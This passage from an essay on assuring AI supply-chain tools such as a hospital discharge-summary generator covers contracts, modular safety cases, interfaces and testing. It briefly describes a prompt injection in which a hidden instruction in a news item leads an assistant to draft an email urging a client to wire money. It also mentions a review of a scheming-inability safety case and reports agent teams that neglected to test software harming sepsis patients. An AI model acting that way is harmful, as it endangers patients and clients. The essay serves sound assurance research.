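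Testing the parts is therefore a slow way to get a single overall figure, but many of the individual tests take little effort, and some results remain valid after a change. A program can instantly check whether a known note is in the request or whether the filter altered a draft, while a clinician needs much longer to compare a draft with the full notes.

### What a new model changes

Suppose the provider retires the model and the records company has to use another. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the contracts themselves carry over when the model changes, but the failure rates have to be measured again. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how to find out what else a change affects. If a payment company changes its access policy, for example, engineers can trace which contracts rely on the old policy and recheck those. For the discharge tool, the result would look something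 like this:

| Evidence | After the model changes |
|---|---|
| The retrieval software finds the medication plans | Still valid, unless the company changes the retrieval settings too |
| The model reports every planned change | Needs 598 new tests under the same contract |
| The filter leaves drafts unaltered | Needs new tests if the new drafts differ in length, wording or format |
| The request suits the model | Needs a new check, because models divide text into tokens differently |
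| The whole tool works | Needs a new test |

The filter is easy to overlook, but the fine-tuning experiments showed that changing the form of a model's answers can make an unchanged safety classifier raise false alarms.

Replacing the model calls most of the evidence into question, far more than replacing the filter would. Modular evidence therefore saves the least work after a model replacement, which is one of the most common and important changes. It helps more when many hospitals use the same tool, because the records company can test the new model once for all of them, and each hospital can keep its own evidence about where its clinicians write their plans.

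### How every component can pass and the draft still fail

If the surgeons write their plans for blood thinners in a seventh type of note, the draft will omit the blood thinner even though the retrieval software fetches everything in the six listed types, the model includes every change it receives, and the filter doesn't change the draft.

No component has broken its contract. *ScenicProver* (2025), which applies contracts to systems that contain machine learning, uses a standard logical definition: a contract is met if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. A contract with a false assumption therefore counts as met, whatever happens to the patient. If 4% of patients have a plan in an unlisted type of note, up to 5.7% of drafts could fail, or 1,140 a year instead of 340.

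Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts in which a small breach of an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. This requires measuring how far a situation is from the assumed one. Engineers can do this for speeds and distances, but Bensalem and colleagues say nobody has yet done it for the meaning of language.

The ferry project suggests a simpler remedy of making somebody responsible for each assumption. The hospital could guarantee that its clinicians use the listed types of note, and could check a sample of records every month. McGeorge and Glomsrud also recommend examining each connection between components as carefully as the components themselves. The reviewer asks whether one component's guarantee could be true while the next component's assumption is false.

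Unstated assumptions are harder to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of its own. The external reviewers noted that the argument applied to "internal deployment", but DeepMind had not clarified whether this included the rest of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Without knowing who would use the model and for what, the reviewers could not judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the risk.

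A harm can also fall outside every contract. All three contracts for the discharge tool concern medication changes. A draft could report every change correctly and still recommend earlier follow-up for men than for women, or be so long that the family doctor misses the important line. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that a risk may come from how suppliers' technologies interact rather than from any one supplier's decision, and may not appear until a customer uses the system.

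### Why engineers divide the work anyway

McGeorge and Glomsrud first tried to write one continuous argument that the ferry was safe. They gave up because it needed too many steps and connections, and because the companies did not necessarily want to share every detail with one another. They then wrote one module for each contract and one for each connection. The system that holds the ferry in position was complex but already had a good record, so they could rely on its existing evidence and concentrate on the new navigation software. This is only one project, described by people who worked on it, but the discharge tool raises a similar confidentiality problem. With a contract, a records company could guarantee what its prompt achieves without revealing the wording.

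Lee and colleagues propose something similar for safety cases. They would build each case as a network of reusable modules and change only the specific claims and evidence for a new system. For example, a records company building a tool for referral letters could reuse its module on whether the filter accepts descriptions of injuries. The old evidence would apply only if the letters met the same assumptions as the summaries.

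Other industries have worked this way for years. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, a supplier can develop a part such as a braking controller before it knows which car will use it. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and assures the part's safety on that basis. The carmaker then has to check that its car meets those assumptions.

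Audits of service companies, such as payroll or cloud providers, use a similar division. In the United States, accountants' reports on these companies' controls often list "complementary user entity controls", tasks left to the customer, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. A customer that neglects these tasks cannot rely on the report's conclusions. An audit of the discharge tool could likewise state that its result depends on doctors opening the notes before they sign.

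These precedents apply only in part. A hospital cannot measure whether a record is "ordinary clinical English" nearly as precisely as a carmaker can measure whether the voltage supplied to a controller stays within limits. A language model may also fail on a record that looks perfectly ordinary.

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that separately developed tools for overseeing AI don't fit together because their makers have no common way to write rules. They divide oversight into five layers:

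- **Legibility:** people can see what the system did and why.
- **Specification:** people write down what they want in a form that software can check.
- **Mediation:** controls stand between the system and whatever it can affect.
- **Evaluation:** tests and monitors assess whether the system behaves as intended.
- **Escalation:** problems reach a person who can act on them.

Each layer has to serve six concerns, such as security and accountability. Kumar and Jha consider specification the least developed layer, with no shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining rules, or procedures for changing them. In their example, a financial firm's assistant reads a news item with a hidden instruction and drafts an email that urges a client to wire money. The logs were complete, and the assistant had permission only to draft emails. The firm lacked a written rule that news may inform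 a summary but may not lead to a recommendation that the client act.

A hospital could similarly require the draft to list every medicine the patient took on admission as continued, changed, paused or stopped. Software could use this rule to hold back a draft, count failures in tests and alert the safety team. If the hospital revised the rule, all three uses would change with it. Ordinary code could do most of the checking. The financial firm's rule is harder to enforce because software has to decide whether a sentence recommends an action. If a language model makes that decision, it will sometimes be wrong.

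The proposal is at an early stage. Kumar and Jha base their diagnosis on the systems they looked at and have left a structured survey for later. Their prototype, CARMA, is for agents that move and transform data, and it is still under development.

### Are the parts really separate?

Neumann and Singh describe AI supply chains as non-modular, because combining components can produce effects that none of them has alone. They borrow the image of a "blended soup" from *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025). Unlike toy bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, the ingredients of a soup cannot be taken out again. If the soup tastes wrong, the cause may be one ingredient or a particular combination.

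Hopkins and colleagues use fine-tuning as their main example. Once a company has trained a model further on its own data, different combinations of original model and data could have produced the same behaviour, so the company cannot tell from the behaviour which was at fault. The company may also be unaware of links further up the chain, such as overlap between its data and the data used to train the original model, which can make the fine-tuned model overconfident on those cases. If the original model changes, the company may be unable to undo the effect.

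Contracts can handle some of this. A fine-tuned model can be a single component with its own contract and tests, just as the table above treats the model and its system prompt as one. The retrieval software is easier to separate, because an auditor can read the text it outputs before the model receives it. Neumann and Singh themselves accept that some components can still be separated and audited individually. They want audits of interactions to complement tests of models.

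Agents are harder to divide into separate parts. An agent that chooses its tools while it works has no fixed list of components, so nobody can write all the contracts in advance. A hospital could restrict the agent to a few approved tools, although this would make it less useful.

Lee and colleagues identify a related limit. Having safe components is rarely enough to make a system safe when the behaviour in question emerges only in use. Traditional engineers often reason that if all the components are safe, the system is safe, which works for a fixed control, such as cutting off a system's network access so that it cannot send data out.

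### When nobody owns the result

Dividing the work also affects how responsible people feel for it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 engineers and other practitioners who worked on AI. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but many thought that preventing it was the job of someone else, usually earlier or later in the chain. One engineer, who had built a machine translation demonstration from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the software he had used. He said of biased translations that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers kept him away from the users.

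If the discharge tool left out the blood thinner, each company could likewise blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. Contracts could make this worse by giving each company a document to prove that it had done its part.

The interviews record what engineers believed but don't measure how much harm followed, and they predate most of today's applications. They do include examples of people who looked beyond their own component. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection tool into one that identifies people. Widder and Nafus describe three ways forward: define each person's duties more clearly within the existing division of work, strengthen the connections between companies, or abandon the division and build software together with the people it affects. The third might suit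 a hospital that develops its own tool, but it is unlikely to suit a supplier with hundreds of customers.

### Teams of agents that divide a job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested a similar problem in software agents. It gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which one manager divided the work and eight programmers each wrote a part. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. On the test patients, catching that many would have cost at least $1,445 on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

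The researchers ran most versions of the experiment about 30 times for each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its result on another.

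The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. In the sepsis task, the researchers recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to repair it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught on average 24 points more cases than a team's, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours.

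This analysis does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its assessments, although it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

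| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 13 (could be chance) |
| A safety document written by the manager | 15 |
| One programmer in charge of safety | 26 |
| A safety document and one programmer in charge | 32 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 |

The programmer in charge of safety had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and could change any part of it, including parts written by others. The document seems instead to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts, but it did not lead to more testing. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions mentioned safety. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably close it either.

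All the agents were Claude models, and they were building a program, not auditing one. Unlike companies in a supply chain, they also had no commercial interests. The experiment still suggests a risk in dividing oversight into parts. If each auditor checks only one component, the finished tool may go untested, even if everyone is told they are responsible for it.

### Separate evidence and tests of the whole

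The best way to check the discharge tool is to collect evidence about each component and also test the whole, because each kind of test covers a weakness of the other. Suppose clinicians compare 299 drafts with the full notes and find 12 that lack a medication change. If the contracts were right and the failure rate were at most 1.7%, 12 or more failures would occur by chance at most about 0.6% of the time. So some guarantee or assumption is probably false, and the component records help to find it. If the missing plans were not in the requests, the fault lies in retrieval or in the assumption about where clinicians write.

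Some clinicians should also read drafts without a checklist, because counting broken guarantees will miss harms that the contracts don't cover. One organisation needs both the duty to test the whole tool and the power to repair it. For the discharge tool, this should normally be the records company, with the hospital helping to compare drafts with complete records.

Good interfaces between components make all of this easier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is about machines such as self-driving cars, but most of its list of what an interface should specify also applies to a hospital tool. The first five rows of the table come from that list, and the last four address the failures described above.

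| What the interface should state | Example for the discharge tool |
|---|---|
| What the information means | "Current medicines" means those at discharge, not on admission |
| Where it came from | The note and date behind each medication change |
| How certain it is | Two notes give different doses |
| When the guarantee applies | Records of up to 20,000 tokens, in English |
| What happens outside those conditions | The tool marks the draft as incomplete instead of guessing |
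| How often the guarantee fails, and for which version | At most 0.5% of requests, measured on the model version in use |
| Who must satisfy each assumption | The hospital makes sure that plans are in the listed types of note |
| What the guarantee leaves out | Differences in follow-up between men and women |
| How the other companies learn of changes | Notice before any new model or prompt goes live |

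Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that interfaces of this kind prevent harm in hospitals. EU law requires model providers to document only part of the list, so a records company has to negotiate for the rest or measure the failure rates itself.
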